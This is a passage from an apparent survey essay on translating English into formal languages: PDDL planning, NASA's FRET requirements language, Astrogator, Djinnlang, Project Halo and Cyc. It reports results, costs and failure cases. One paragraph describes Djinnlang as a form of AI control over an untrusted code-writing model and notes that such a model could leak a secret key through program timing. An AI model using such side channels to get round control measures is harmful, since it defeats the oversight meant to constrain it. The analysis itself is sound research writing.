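On the blocks problems, the explicit description raised Gemma 2 27B's score by 80 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 56, but DeepSeek-R1's by only 3. On the delivery problems, DeepSeek-R1 gained 55 points and the weaker models gained nothing. Expert knowledge seems to help a model most when the model is only just capable of using it, and the capability required seems to depend on the domain.

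The Llama models failed at a more basic level, making syntax errors such as writing `:preconditions` instead of `:precondition`, a keyword that appears only in the domain file. When Huang and Zhang supplied a partly filled template for the two files, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0 to 45 correct on the explicit blocks problems.

Familiar names can also make a model less accurate. In one version of the blocks domain, unrelated words replace all the names, so that `clear` becomes `province` and `holding` becomes `pain`. With the explicit description, Gemma 2 9B solved 99 of 100 problems in this version, compared with 10 in the normal version. The two versions used different problems, so the comparison isn't exact. But perhaps the model copied the rules from the description when it had no remembered version to use instead, which would fit the unwanted types in Planetarium.

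Since then, language models have become much better at writing domain files. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, let a model write and revise both files using a syntax checker, a planner and a second model call that reads the plan and looks for mistakes. The model starts from a loose description and a list of action names. A simulator with the true rules then tests the final plan. The results for 106 problems in four domains were:

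| Model | Problems solved | Attempts without valid PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 11 | 45 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 1 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 99 |

The best model solved 90% of the problems without an expert's domain file, compared with 75% when it planned directly. The weakest models mostly failed to produce valid files. Gemma 4 31B did better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, so parameter count is only a rough guide to how well a model translates.

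Even methods that generate domains often need a good deal of human help. The method in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) starts from an English description of each action and of some of the possible facts. Someone still has to decide what the actions are, but no longer has to know PDDL.

None of these experiments tests the same model on the same requests with and without an expert's domain file. The closest comparison is Llama 3.1 8B on package deliveries. It produced no solvable pair of files in Huang and Zhang's experiment, but reached 78% in Jiang and colleagues' after training and with a fixed domain file. The training probably accounts for much of that gain, since the untrained model did badly across all 13 domains even with the domain files. The blocks and similar textbook domains are too easy to show whether an expert's file still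 makes a difference for the strongest current models.

### Facts the request leaves unsaid

A perfect domain file would not have fixed most of GPT-4o's mistakes on the natural blocks problems. Huang and Zhang examined 20 of its failures and found errors in the problem file in 18, but in the domain file in only two. A common error was to leave out that a block is clear, which any person would infer from reading that the block is on top of a stack. Having `clear` among the preconditions might have led GPT-4o to include it, but it would still have had to work out which blocks were clear.

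Other domains have more of these facts. LLM+P failed on all 20 of its floor-painting tasks, and Liu and colleagues give an example in which the problem file left the tiles disconnected. People describe a floor as a five-by-five grid, but Planetarium's version of the domain needs 40 separate facts about which tile is next to which. If one is missing, the robot may be unable to reach a tile, or it may take a longer route without anyone noticing.

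If the planner finds no plan, the system can rerun the translator. But the translator may then add facts until some plan exists, much as a model may revise a Lean statement until it compiles. In Rosa and colleagues' tests on three further AutoPlanBench domains, repair rounds lowered the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. The judge was not a reliable safeguard. People who inspected 24 outputs agreed with it on only 13, and it had accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones.

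An expert can, however, put unstated rules about actions in the domain file. In one PDDLCoder domain, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The description doesn't say that a ring can't be moved while another ring is on top of it, and the models' plans often broke this rule. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 93% of these problems when a second call checked the plan for such mistakes, but 40% without that check. An expert could have written the rule once as a precondition, but without one, Laule and colleagues needed a model with enough common sense to detect the problem each time.

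The starting state doesn't have to come from the request. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) studies video game testing. A planning expert writes the domain file, which can be used for hundreds of tests and needs changes only after major changes to the game. A program reads the starting state directly from the game, so the translator only has to write the goal.

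### Vague goals and goals the domain cannot express

Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from people at their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain, and for these the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 gave the right answer 92–96% of the time. The smaller, faster models did about as well as the flagship models from the same companies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the domain and starting state already provided, a stronger translator no longer brought much benefit in these tests.

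Some goals were too vague. "Build an army of 5 tanks" has no single translation if the game has several kinds of tank. The person might accept any kind, but neither the request nor the domain file specifies this. "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" was listed as an expressible goal, but a plain PDDL goal can only include the amount, so the speed would have to go into a separate instruction to minimise time or cost.

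Other goals are clear but can't be expressed in the domain. The shooting game's domain file covers weapons, ammunition and health. It can express the goal of eliminating a particular bot, but not of eliminating it with a shotgun or of jumping ten times. An expert could extend the domain to cover both, as AlphaGeometry's developers extended their language.

Extending the domain doesn't help with every request. A PDDL goal is normally a condition on the final state, so it can't express that one weapon takes longer than another to destroy a tank, because that requires comparing two plans. Another tester wanted to verify that players can't shoot without ammunition. Even if the translator found a way to check this with the planner, the result would only confirm what the expert had written in the domain file, not whether the game itself follows that rule.

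The most worrying errors are goals that a model writes for requests it should have rejected. An early version of Balyo and colleagues' prompt led to many of these. Adding examples of why a goal might be impossible to express reduced the number, but each model still made two to four such errors on the 45 inexpressible goals. If a translator drops "with a shotgun" and writes a goal that only requires the bot's elimination, the planner will return a valid plan, and the tester may believe the shotgun works.

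## Engineering requirements in restricted English

A translator that accepts any English will sometimes write a goal for a request it should have rejected, as the planning translators did. One remedy is to accept only sentences that follow a fixed grammar. An ordinary program can then translate every such sentence, much as a compiler translates code, and return an error message for anything else. The translator needs no intelligence, but the person making the request has to learn the grammar and write in it.

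Engineers who build safety-critical systems have good reason to accept this trade, because ambiguous requirements can be dangerous and software can analyse only formal ones. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program for writing requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed and lists earlier uses in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

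### Fields and templates

Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, divide a FRETISH sentence into six fields. Their example is a requirement for an autopilot that controls how far an aircraft rolls to one side:

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scope (optional) | the mode or period in which the requirement applies | in roll_hold mode |
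| condition (optional) | what triggers the requirement | left out |
| component | the part of the system that must comply | RollAutopilot |
| shall | a fixed keyword | shall |
| timing (optional) | when the response must happen | always |
| response | what must be true | satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode |

The original FRETISH has eight options for scope, two for condition and ten for timing, including the option to leave the field out where that applies. This gives 160 combinations. NASA's team generated a formula for each one in advance, with gaps for the names. When an engineer types a sentence, FRET identifies the combination, looks up its formula and fills in the gaps. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of combinations to 560 by adding probabilities and a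 new type of condition.

These templates are the curated part. To test them, Mavridou and colleagues generated random models of a system's behaviour. One program used the rules of FRETISH to compute whether each requirement should hold, and another evaluated the formula. The tests covered all 560 combinations, but not every possible behaviour.

### One requirement, four formulas

FRET's formulas use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which treats time as a sequence of points. Its main symbols are:

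- `X p`: p is true at the next point
- `F p`: p is true now or at some later point
- `G p`: p is true now and at every later point
- `p U q`: p stays true until q becomes true
- `!`, `&`, `|` and `->`: not, and, or, and if … then

Take the requirement "The autopilot shall hold the altitude whenever altitude hold is selected." An engineer might use the names `selected` and `holding`, and write:

```
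if selected the autopilot shall always satisfy holding
```

Mavridou and colleagues' rules build the formula from the timing outwards. "Always" becomes `G holding`. "If" refers to the moment when `selected` changes from false to true, which is `!selected & X selected`, and an extra clause covers the case where it is true from the start. Without a probability, the result is:

```
G((!selected & X selected) -> X G holding) & (selected -> G holding)
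```

In words: whenever `selected` becomes true, `holding` must be true from then on, and if `selected` is true at the start, `holding` must be true throughout. This is not what the engineer wanted. The autopilot would have to hold the altitude forever, even after the pilot had switched altitude hold off in order to land. Small changes to the sentence give quite different requirements:

| Condition and timing | Formula | When the autopilot must hold the altitude |
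|---|---|---|
| if selected, no timing | `G((!selected & X selected) -> X F holding) & (selected -> F holding)` | at some point after selection |
| if selected, immediately | `G((!selected & X selected) -> X holding) & (selected -> holding)` | at the moment of selection |
| if selected, always | `G((!selected & X selected) -> X G holding) & (selected -> G holding)` | from selection onwards, forever |
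| whenever selected, immediately | `G(selected -> holding)` | at every point while it is selected |

Only the last is right. The first is wrong because FRET defaults to "eventually" when the timing is missing. "Whenever" is a recent addition. Before 2025, an engineer could get the same formula by leaving out the condition and writing "the autopilot shall always satisfy selected => holding".

FRET translates all four sentences correctly, so the engineer has to notice the difference. The tool helps by explaining each requirement in ordinary English and drawing a diagram of when it applies. It also has a simulator in which the engineer can switch signals on and off and see whether the requirement holds. Switching both `selected` and `holding` off would reveal the mistake with "always", if the engineer thinks to try it.

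### Do real requirements fit a fixed list?

FRETISH draws on an earlier collection of templates by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. Their example of why people need templates is a rule for a lift: between a call from a floor and the doors opening there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL this is:

```
G((call & F open) ->
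  ((!atfloor & !open) U (open |
  ((atfloor & !open) U (open |
  ((!atfloor & !open) U (open |
  ((atfloor & !open) U (open |
  (!atfloor U open))))))))))
```

With templates, the user chooses the pattern "at most twice" and the scope "between", then fills in `atfloor`, `call` and `open`.

To find out how often such templates would be enough, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They matched 511 (92%) to one of their patterns. Three patterns covered about 80%: something must always be followed by something else, something must always be true, or something must never happen.

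The other 44 specifications show that even a list designed by experts leaves gaps. The 92% includes 49 specifications that fitted only variants discovered during the survey. Without those, the share would be 83%. FRETISH has gaps too. None of its ten timings counts events, so an engineer who wanted to express the lift rule would probably have to define a counter outside the sentence.

After Dwyer and colleagues developed the patterns, they and their associates wrote 139 specifications, all of which fitted one of the patterns. The patterns may have helped people express what they wanted, or people may have stopped writing requirements that didn't fit. Some evidence supports the first explanation, since the later specifications were more varied, with a third applying only to part of a system's run, compared with 5% before. But a survey of finished specifications leaves out any requirements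 that people gave up on.

About ten of the 555 specifications were plainly wrong, and Dwyer and colleagues counted them as matching a pattern when the intention was clear. They expected patterns to make specifications quicker to write and more often correct. Their evidence was anecdotal, mainly from teaching, and they noted that only experiments with users could establish these benefits.

### Ten months on an engine controller

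An industrial trial gives a better idea of the work left to the user. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, used FRET on the software controller of an aircraft engine. An aerospace company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. The first requirement began, "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". In FRETISH it became:

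```
if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller
shall satisfy (controlObjectives)
```

A very simple translator could do this, but the translation leaves almost all of the requirement's meaning open. The three names are undefined, and timing that isn't specified is taken to mean "eventually", so the controller would formally comply if it met its objectives once, at any time after the fault.

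Farrell and colleagues then met the company's engineers for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings when necessary. "Sensor faults" turned out to mean that a reading was missing or differed from its normal value by more than a set percentage. "Tracking pilot commands" also had a precise meaning that the English did not convey. From the discussions, the team learned when each requirement should start and stop applying, which the original text did not mention. They had also misunderstood some of the text at first.

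By the end, the 14 general requirements had 28 detailed ones beneath them. Much of the added detail came from the meetings, not from existing documents, so a better translator could not have supplied it. The company's engineers called the FRETISH versions "much more clear" and said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning behind the natural-language requirements". They already knew other formal tools, so other engineers might find FRET harder to use. At NASA, Giannakopoulou and colleagues noticed that developers needed help at first but soon became effective, because their requirements tended to repeat the same patterns.

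FRETISH itself caused some difficulties. It could not express "for every sensor", so Farrell and colleagues wrote `sensorValue(S)` and relied on readers to understand that S could be any sensor. Many requirements also repeated the same definitions, which the team kept consistent by hand.

Some of the detailed requirements may also contain a logical mistake. Their condition joins three types of sensor fault with "or" and then adds the pilot's command with "and", without brackets around the faults. Under the usual convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", the pilot's command matters only for the last type, a missing reading. The restricted grammar covers the overall structure of the sentence, but engineers can still make logical mistakes in the expressions they put into it.

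### Language models as a first step

A language model could write the restricted sentences, and the engineer could check them. Mavridou and colleagues discuss using structured English this way, as an intermediate step between a language model's text and the formal requirement. This brings back a translator that guesses what people mean, which the safety argument is meant to avoid. But its output is a short English sentence that the engineer can read, and an ordinary program converts that sentence into the formal requirement.

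*A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that Req2Spec, a language-processing tool that translates requirements directly, correctly formalized 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models directly translate 15 free-English requirements, five times each, and checked the 450 formulas by hand. On a first attempt, the success rate ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The strongest current models would presumably do better.

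The errors had little to do with how complicated a requirement looked. Every model succeeded every time on a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, which was to retry a failed connection until one of several things happened. But only 5 of 30 attempts were correct for a requirement that allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did.

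FRETISH would not necessarily prevent this. A requirement with the scope "except in", which looks like the obvious choice, doesn't apply during the excepted mode. The engineer needs a second sentence stating that in this mode the system shall *never* permit the override. FRET's diagram would at least show that the first sentence places no requirement on that period.

Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of basic statements, such as "connection successful", before it translates. In 29 cases the models had formulated these statements badly, for example by combining several events into one statement. With a vetted list, the translator would not have to formulate the statements, but someone would have to write the list for each system.

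### Astrogator: letting the user confirm the meaning

*Astrogator* applies a restricted language to Ansible, a programming language for setting up and managing computers remotely. Councilman, Fu and colleagues designed it for people who cannot read the code a language model writes for them (*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, 2025).

The user's request first becomes a *formal query*, such as "create virtual environment with python="3.10" in /user/home/venv", which the user confirms is right. A language model writes the Ansible program from the original request. A verifier translates the program and the query into a simple language that describes changes to a computer's state, and compares their effects across the possible starting states.

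Some details would be hard for the user to confirm. For instance, the package numpy is called `python3-numpy` on Debian. The query uses the plain name "numpy", and a manually written knowledge base supplies the right name for each operating system. As with `Nat.Prime`, an expert makes the technical choice once, and the user only has to recognize the familiar word.

Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 tasks. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs, of which 334 were correct. The verifier accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

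Of the 57 correct programs the system rejected, 39 failed because its knowledge base gave only one answer where several were valid. For example, it listed one location for the zsh shell, although another worked equally well. The other 18 used Ansible features that the system didn't support.

Most of the wrong acceptances came from one task, copying a file on the remote computer. In 49 cases the program copied a file from the user's own computer instead. The verifier accepted these programs because the result would be the same if the two files had the same contents. It can list such assumptions for the user to approve, but in the test it accepted any program that satisfied the query.

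Seven others resembled the manual override error. A query to create a file if it doesn't exist doesn't specify what should happen if it does, and some programs overwrote the existing file. Councilman and colleagues suggest that the language could treat such a query as also prohibiting changes to an existing file.

The 83% and 92% apply only to the verifier. Councilman and colleagues wrote all 21 queries themselves, so the test did not measure how well a language model would write them or how often users would approve a wrong one. The knowledge base is small, and the query language mainly covers files, users and software packages. The researchers expect the approach to suit narrow fields best, because a general programming language would need either a much more limited query language or queries full of technical detail.

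### Djinnlang: requiring a complete specification

Missing conditions have caused trouble throughout these examples. *Djinnlang*, a language by Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, is designed to catch many of them. Its users write only specifications. An ordinary program turns each specification into a set of proof tasks, and a language model writes both the code and the proofs, which a verifier called Dafny checks. With some names changed, the specification for finding the largest number in a list is:

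```
func largest(nums: seq<int>) -> r: int
requires |nums| >= 1:
    r in nums
    for n in nums:
        n <= r
```

The list must contain at least one number. The result r must be in the list, and no number in the list may be greater than r. Besides showing that the code satisfies these conditions, the language model must prove that every valid input has exactly one permitted output. If p(x) means that the input x is valid and q(x, o) means that the specification permits the output o, the two requirements are:

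- **Unambiguity:** if p(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) are all true, then o₁ = o₂.
- **Existence:** if p(x) is true, then q(x, o) is true for some o.

If the user forgets the line `r in nums`, the specification permits 5, 6 or any larger number for a list containing 3 and 5, so it cannot be proved unambiguous. But if the user writes `r <= n` instead of `n <= r`, the specification describes the smallest number, which is still exactly one permitted result, and every proof succeeds. The rule therefore catches many omissions, but it does not catch a specification that completely describes the wrong result.

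Users can protect themselves by specifying the same thing in several ways. In a specification for printing whole numbers, for example, an extra line requires every character to be a digit from 0 to 9. If the user mistypes the rule for calculating the digits, the two lines may contradict each other, in which case the existence proof fails.

A complete specification also has to settle details its writer may not care about, such as which of two Smiths comes first when customers are sorted by surname. Henniger and colleagues plan to allow some freedom in future, for instance over the wording of error messages.

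The language was tested on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 proof tasks. Including one round of optimization, Claude took about 21 hours to produce the three programs, at an estimated cost of $1,026. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes, at an estimated cost of $47. Claude's programs ran much faster. Its optimized Sudoku solver finished the hardest test in 0.13 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds.

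Henniger and colleagues describe the arrangement as a strong form of AI control, since an untrusted model writes the code but has no freedom over what the code outputs. The model still determines how fast the program runs, so a program with the right outputs could leak a secret key through its timing. Djinnlang also can't describe programs in which several processes share changing data. If the language model fails to find a proof, the user can't tell whether the specification is impossible to meet, the proof is hard or the model is too weak.

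The specifications take a lot of writing. The compressor's specification has 81 lines, while GPT-6 Astra's first working version has 72 lines of code, not counting proofs. Djinnlang's own translator, which Henniger and colleagues rewrote in Djinnlang, needed 4,088 lines of specification for 4,715 lines of code, although they did not try to keep the specification short. Attempts to prove it revealed four bugs in the draft.

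For the three test programs, Henniger and colleagues had a language model write the specifications too, then checked them carefully. This saves the user most of the writing, but a specification that completely describes the wrong program will pass every automatic check, so someone who knows what the program should do still has to read it.

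## Project Halo and Cyc: encoding textbook science and common sense by hand

A Djinnlang specification describes one program, but two older projects tried to encode far more. Project Halo turned parts of science textbooks into formal rules so that a computer could answer exam questions about them. Cyc, which began in 1984, set out to write down the common sense that textbooks leave out. People wrote most of both libraries by hand, long before language models could translate English into logic.

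### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan, the company that managed Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's business and charitable projects, started Project Halo in 2002. The long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions about much of science and explain its reasoning. A six-month pilot tested how close existing technology came to that goal. Vulcan chose 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook and gave three teams four months to encode them. The research institute SRI International led one team, which included Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The other two teams came from the companies Ontoprise and Cycorp, the developer of Cyc.

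Ontoprise built its library from scratch, using 41 concepts and 47 relations in 345 rules for answering questions. SRI's team, which had four chemists, used an existing library of general notions to help encode about 150 laws and 65 terms. Cycorp added about 1,000 concepts to 14,000 already in Cyc, which made its library roughly a hundred times as large as either of the others.

Vulcan then released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American school students take to earn college credit. None of the systems could read the English questions, so specialists from each team had two weeks to translate them into logic. A committee checked that the translations were faithful. A translation broke the rules if an imagined student who knew both English and the formal language could infer more from the formal question than from the English one. This made it harder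 for the specialists to include part of the answer in the question.

Three chemistry professors graded the results, and all three ranked the SRI team first. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems answered between 30% and 50% of the questions correctly. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that SRI's score was equivalent to a 3 out of 5 on the AP exam, which is enough for credit at some leading universities. The average human score was 2.82, but human candidates have to know the whole course, while the systems had to know only 70 pages of it.

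The organisers estimated that each team spent about $10,000 per page, or some $700,000 in all. Many of the lost marks came from chemistry that the teams had encoded wrongly, at the wrong level of detail or without a necessary assumption. The professors also marked the explanations and scored them lower than the answers. Some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

All three systems failed a few of the questions. One was to find the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and judge whether the value is acceptable. The usual shortcut gives a hydrogen ion concentration of √(Kc), where K measures the acid's strength (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and c is its concentration (10⁻⁵). The result is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid solution alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. Including them gives a concentration of √(Kc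 + 10⁻¹⁴) and a pH just under 7.

A student has to notice that a pH of 7.4 is odd and work out which step caused it. The systems could calculate a pH but could not examine their own calculation. UT-Austin describes this inability to reflect on their reasoning as one of the systems' most intriguing shortcomings.

### Scientists as authors, students as translators

The pilot needed specialists in logic to do both the encoding and the translation. From 2004, Vulcan funded tools that would let other people do this work. The most successful was AURA, which SRI developed with its partners from the pilot. Scientists with 20 hours of training entered the knowledge, and people with four hours of training asked the questions.

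A biologist using AURA draws a diagram instead of writing logic. To encode a passage about cells, the biologist connects a box for "cell" to boxes for "ribosome" and "chromosome", choosing each connection from a fixed list of relations such as "has part". AURA turns the diagram into a rule that every cell has these parts. Biologists can create new concepts, but only the project's logic specialists can add a relation to the list.

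Gunning and colleagues tested how well this worked with 44 textbook pages on cells, DNA and proteins. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 50 new questions, which the testers had chosen to suit AURA's abilities.

| Author of the biology library | Hours of work | Hours per page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 120 | 2.7 | 21 |
| The same user, with more time | 300 | 6.8 | 60 |
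| Experienced user | 120 | 2.7 | 60 |
| Experienced user | about 600 | 13.6 | 76 |

On the full set of new questions, the 600-hour library scored only 47%, and an experienced chemist's library scored 18%. The chemist had concentrated too much on the practice questions. A team of three biologists later encoded the same biology pages in roughly 360 hours and reached 75% on the full set.

The available figures for this phase are in hours rather than cost per page. If an hour of a biologist's time cost $100, the 600-hour library would have cost about $1,400 per page and the team's library about $800, compared with $10,000 in the pilot. The real saving was smaller, because these figures leave out the training, the development of AURA and the general library that the biologists started from. Biology may also be cheaper to encode than chemistry.

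Questioners had to write in a restricted English, somewhat like NASA's FRETISH. In one physics question, a car accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in six seconds, and the student has to find how far it travels. For AURA, the questioner splits this into five short sentences, using the first to introduce the car, the next three to give its initial speed, its final speed and the duration of the drive, and the last to ask for the distance. AURA then draws a diagram of its interpretation for the questioner to approve. It found the right answer, 111 metres, by assuming constant acceleration, which neither version of the question mentions.

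Other questions required more judgement from the translator. In one, a student looks at a cell through an electron microscope, sees a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and has to decide what kind of cell it probably is. The translator must leave out the microscope, avoid the word "probably", which AURA's English does not allow, and turn the four possible answers into four yes-or-no questions. Two of the answers are "eukaryotic cell" and "plant cell". Every plant cell is eukaryotic, so AURA could correctly answer yes to both. The translator would have to know that the expected answer on an exam is usually the more specific one.

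Gunning and colleagues report that questioners usually needed several attempts to find a wording AURA could process, though they give no failure rate for wording alone. In biology and chemistry, most new questioners did as well as experienced ones. New questioners did worse in physics, where they had to describe a whole situation and often supply common sense that the library lacked. The questioners also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when to try again, which someone who needed the answer could not have done.

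Surprisingly, new questioners scored about 20 points higher than experienced ones when using the biology libraries that new users had written. Much of the difference came from unfaithful translations, in which questioners had simplified a question so far that AURA could answer it correctly without making all the inferences the exam required.

The new questioners had only four hours of training, but they already knew the subject well. They needed an A or B in a first-year university course or at least a 4 on the AP exam, so they could probably have answered most of the questions themselves. AURA removed the need for a translator who knew logic, but this test could not show whether someone who didn't know the science could have done the job.

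### How Cyc's authors chose what to write down

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, started Cyc because he thought AI programs failed for lack of ordinary background knowledge. He planned for people to write down enough of it by hand that Cyc could then learn the rest by reading and eventually by doing experiments. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone writes such things down, because readers already know them.

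To find common-sense facts to encode, Cyc's developers looked at random pieces of text and asked what the writer had expected readers to know. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A developer would therefore record that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The developer would then generalise as far as possible, for example from horses to animals, and add related facts, such as that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

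Generalising saves a lot of work. Cyc needs to include the fact that no moose is a mouse, and similar facts for most other pairs of living things. With 10,000 common kinds, there are about 50 million pairs. Cyc's developers covered them with a single rule that two groups in the biological classification do not overlap unless one contains the other.

Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default, and more specific rules can override them. Each rule also belongs to a context, so Cyc can list several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and none in the real world. Defaults and contexts require a far more expressive language than those for geometry or planning. Cyc's language, CycL, can express statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements.

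That made reasoning slow. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised programs, such as one that solves quadratic equations. Its conclusions are also weaker than a proof assistant's, because its rules have exceptions and it has to choose between arguments for and against an answer. The guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro attach to proofs does not cover such an answer, even if the translation is perfect.

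### What Cyc cost and what people used it for

Lenat and Marcus put the work at 2,000 person-years and the library at tens of millions of assertions. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the totals at about 30 million assertions and $200 million. That averages less than $7 per assertion and, at 2,000 hours per person-year, about eight minutes of work. The project estimated that a carefully written rule took about 80 minutes, so most of the 30 million must have received much less time.

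Cycorp tried larger teams and found that they generally produced less in total, because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer.

Cyc found paying customers. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems, and that a document leaked by Edward Snowden suggests the US National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, worked with a related company to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests in English, but the developers first had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

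Liu argues that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offered, and finds no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave them an advantage. Cycorp kept much of its work secret, so outsiders can't check this thoroughly. But Lenat and Marcus describe one use that seems to need a large body of linked knowledge. Given a statistical link between a mutation and a disease, Cyc searched for a chain of biological causes that could explain it. These chains often implied further effects, such as a raised vitamin D level, which researchers could look for in patient records.

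### Translating English into CycL

Cyc needed a good translator more than most systems, because its authors wanted it to learn from ordinary text. The difficulty is that sentences with the same grammar can have different logical forms. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". In logical notation, with s for a Swede, these become:

```
∃k ∀s King(k, s)      there is one k who is king of every s
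∀s ∃m Mother(m, s)    for every s there is some m who is the mother of s
```

To choose the right form, the translator needs facts as well as grammar, such as that a country has one king at a time and that different people generally have different mothers. Cyc's library contains facts like these, so in principle it could help with its own translation, and each new fact would make the next sentence easier to translate.

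Lenat and Marcus concede that, 39 years after the project began, Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough. Translating CycL into English was much easier, because templates could produce stilted but readable sentences.

They also report asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked almost right at first, but it made the date the thing that touched the object, left out "you" and used several wrong names. A current model would presumably do much better, especially with CycL's definitions in its prompt.

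Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such translations. They also suggested generating English from the millions of statements already in CycL and using the English-CycL pairs to correct a language model. But this English, like ConNF's requests, would probably stay close to the formal wording and leave little implicit.

### Too few facts, or knowledge that nobody can list?

The simplest explanation for the disappointing results is that the libraries contained too little knowledge. Lenat and Marcus partly accept this, describing Cyc's library as often not deep and broad enough. If this explanation is right, larger libraries should do better, including on unfamiliar questions, and reading should become easy once they are large enough.

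A rival explanation is that understanding a question takes knowledge that no finite list can supply. On this view, adding facts helps with the questions the authors prepared for, but new questions keep requiring knowledge they did not foresee, so people would have to go on interpreting requests however large the library became.

AURA's biology results favour the first explanation for textbook content. A new author's score almost tripled after 180 more hours of work. But no individual author's library scored above 80%, even on questions the authors had in advance. AURA could not handle diagrams, step-by-step procedures such as balancing a chemical equation, or reasoning about quantities without exact numbers. The phenol question exposed a similar gap. These failures came from missing methods, a problem neither explanation predicts.

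The chemistry pilot allows a rough comparison of libraries of different sizes. The last 25 exam questions went somewhat beyond the textbook pages, and some needed a little common sense. The SRI team's much smaller library did clearly better on these than Cyc, which should have had an advantage. The organisers were surprised, and found no measurable benefit from Cyc's additional knowledge anywhere in the exam. This is evidence against the idea that more facts are enough, but it is not very strong, because Cycorp's team had only four months and may not have connected the chemistry to the rest of Cyc.

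Lenat's forecasts provide a better test because they included numbers. In the early 1990s, he expected Cyc to reach about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995 and then to learn more easily by reading than from its human authors. In 2001, when Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, he predicted it would have 100 million by 2007, which he thought was about as much as a typical person knows. Cyc had 15 million rules by 2016, according to WIRED, and still had not begun to learn mainly by reading. The true threshold could be 100 million, which Cyc never reached, but the theory becomes hard to test if the threshold rises each time Cyc passes it.

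The second explanation accounts better for the problems with translation. People interpreted every question in both Halo phases, and Cyc's handling of English remained weak to the end. The electron microscope example shows why a longer list might not help. AURA's questioners learned to leave out such details, but the microscope would have mattered if the exam had asked whether the cell was alive, since preparing a sample for electron microscopy normally kills the cells. An author could add a rule for this case but would first have to think of it, and the same detail may matter for other reasons in other questions.

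Taken literally, though, the claim about finite lists is wrong. A finite set of rules can have an unlimited number of consequences, as the rule about moose and mice suggests. Today's language models are also finite, yet they can read exam questions like Halo's without anyone rewording them, so the necessary knowledge evidently fits into a computer. But people have not managed to write it down as separate statements and get a program to find the relevant ones at the right moment. I think this weaker version of the second explanation, together with the missing methods, fits the record best.

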